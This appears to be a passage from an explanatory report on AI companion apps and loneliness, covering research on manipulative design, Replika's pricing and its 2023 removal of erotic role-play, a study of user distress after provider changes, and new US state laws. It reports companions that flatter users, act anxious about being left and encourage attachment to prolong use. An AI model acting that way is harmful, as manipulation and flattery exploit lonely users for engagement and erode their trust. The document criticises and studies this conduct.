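In a paper summarised in Tech Policy Press' *New research sheds light on AI companions*, Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025) blame some of the harm from companions on four choices by developers. DIGIT describes what appears to be the same research and lists the choices as encouraging users to share private things, making the chatbot seem human, flattering the user, and adding game-like rewards. These features could keep people chatting for longer than they intended.

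*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that a relationship with a companion has no natural endpoint, unlike a holiday friendship or a fixed course of counselling. The companion stays available for as long as its provider keeps it running, which makes the temporary role that Bahar recommends harder to achieve. The paper also warns about companions that act anxious about being left or make users feel protective of them. It does not test these hypotheses about how harm might arise.

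There is evidence that companions sometimes behave badly towards users. Nanyang Technological University (2026) describes a study in which Zhang Renwen, who co-wrote the inequality argument, examined harmful companion behaviour in 35,390 conversation excerpts. These excerpts can show what kinds of harm occur, but to find out whether manipulation makes people lonelier, researchers would need to compare users of a manipulative companion with users of an otherwise identical companion that isn't manipulative.

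#### Attachment and subscriptions

Companies have a financial reason to encourage attachment. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, expect close relationships to increase use and customer retention. They report that basic conversation on Replika was free, while a subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could choose a relationship status for their companion, such as partner or spouse.

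At those prices, Maria would pay about $80 if she subscribed monthly and cancelled after making friends in her fourth month. Tom would pay $300 for a lifetime subscription, or about $350 for five years of annual ones, so the company would earn more from Tom, who stayed lonely. In *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, Uğuz (2026) argues that people who easily form intense attachments or become over-reliant are ideal users for companion companies. Muldoon and Parke (2025) criticise companions in *Cruel companionship* for exploiting loneliness and turning intimacy into a commodity.

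But useful products also keep their customers. People wear reading glasses for decades because the glasses work, and Tom may renew his subscription because his evenings are more pleasant with the app than without it. A flat subscription doesn't necessarily reward long sessions either. Once Tom has bought a lifetime subscription, each extra hour of chat adds to the company's computing bill and brings in no revenue unless he also buys add-ons. The company needs him to value the companion enough to pay, and he might do so because it helps him or because he feels unable to leave it.

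Retention figures can't separate those reasons, but a company could ask long-standing users whether they still enjoy their chats. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people wanted the AI more while liking it less, so daily use doesn't necessarily mean that a subscriber is satisfied.

### When a provider changes a companion

People who depend on a companion also depend on the company that runs it. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. The company removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had previously engaged in it now replied "let's change the subject", which some users said felt like sexual rejection or heartbreak. In March the company let people who had signed up before February restore their original companions.

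De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that users' posts after the change showed mourning and worse mental health. They also surveyed 101 active Replika users, who felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. These users were recruited from Reddit communities about Replika, so they were probably more attached than most.

*Disrupted Companionship* tested whether Replika was an exception by comparing 30 changes that 19 providers made between February 2023 and May 2026. The changes included shutdowns, removed features, new restrictions and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025. The researchers measured signs of distress in Reddit posts before and after each change and used other communities to adjust for wider trends.

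Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Loneliness did not rise across all the events, but it increased more when a provider removed more of what had sustained the relationship. Several kinds of distress were also worse when providers offered users less help with the change, such as data export or continued access to the old version.

The study probably overstates the effect of an ordinary update. Unless a change cut off access completely, the researchers included it only if they found documented complaints from users. They also measured posts in whole communities, so some of the increase may have come from upset users posting more often. Still, the results suggest that a companion that relieves Tom's loneliness also gives him a new way to lose company, and unlike Maria, he may not have a friend to call if that happens.

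### Legal safeguards

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires them to tell users they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires this disclosure when a reasonable person might be misled. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break. In many other countries, companions are subject only to the general rules for consumer apps, according to the press release on the inequality paper. The researchers want governments to add limits on emotionally manipulative features and rules on age-appropriate design.

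The New York and California requirements address deception and self-harm more directly than loneliness. De Freitas, Li, Kirk and their colleagues did not test such reminders, and there are reasons to doubt that they would reduce loneliness. Few of the regular companion users in Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes's survey chatted long enough at a time to reach a three-hour reminder. Many users already doubt that the AI has feelings. The reminder could hurt others, like the Character.AI user who felt lonelier on remembering that the character was fictitious. Researchers could test this by showing the reminder to a random half of an app's users and asking both halves how lonely they feel, immediately afterwards and again a few weeks later.
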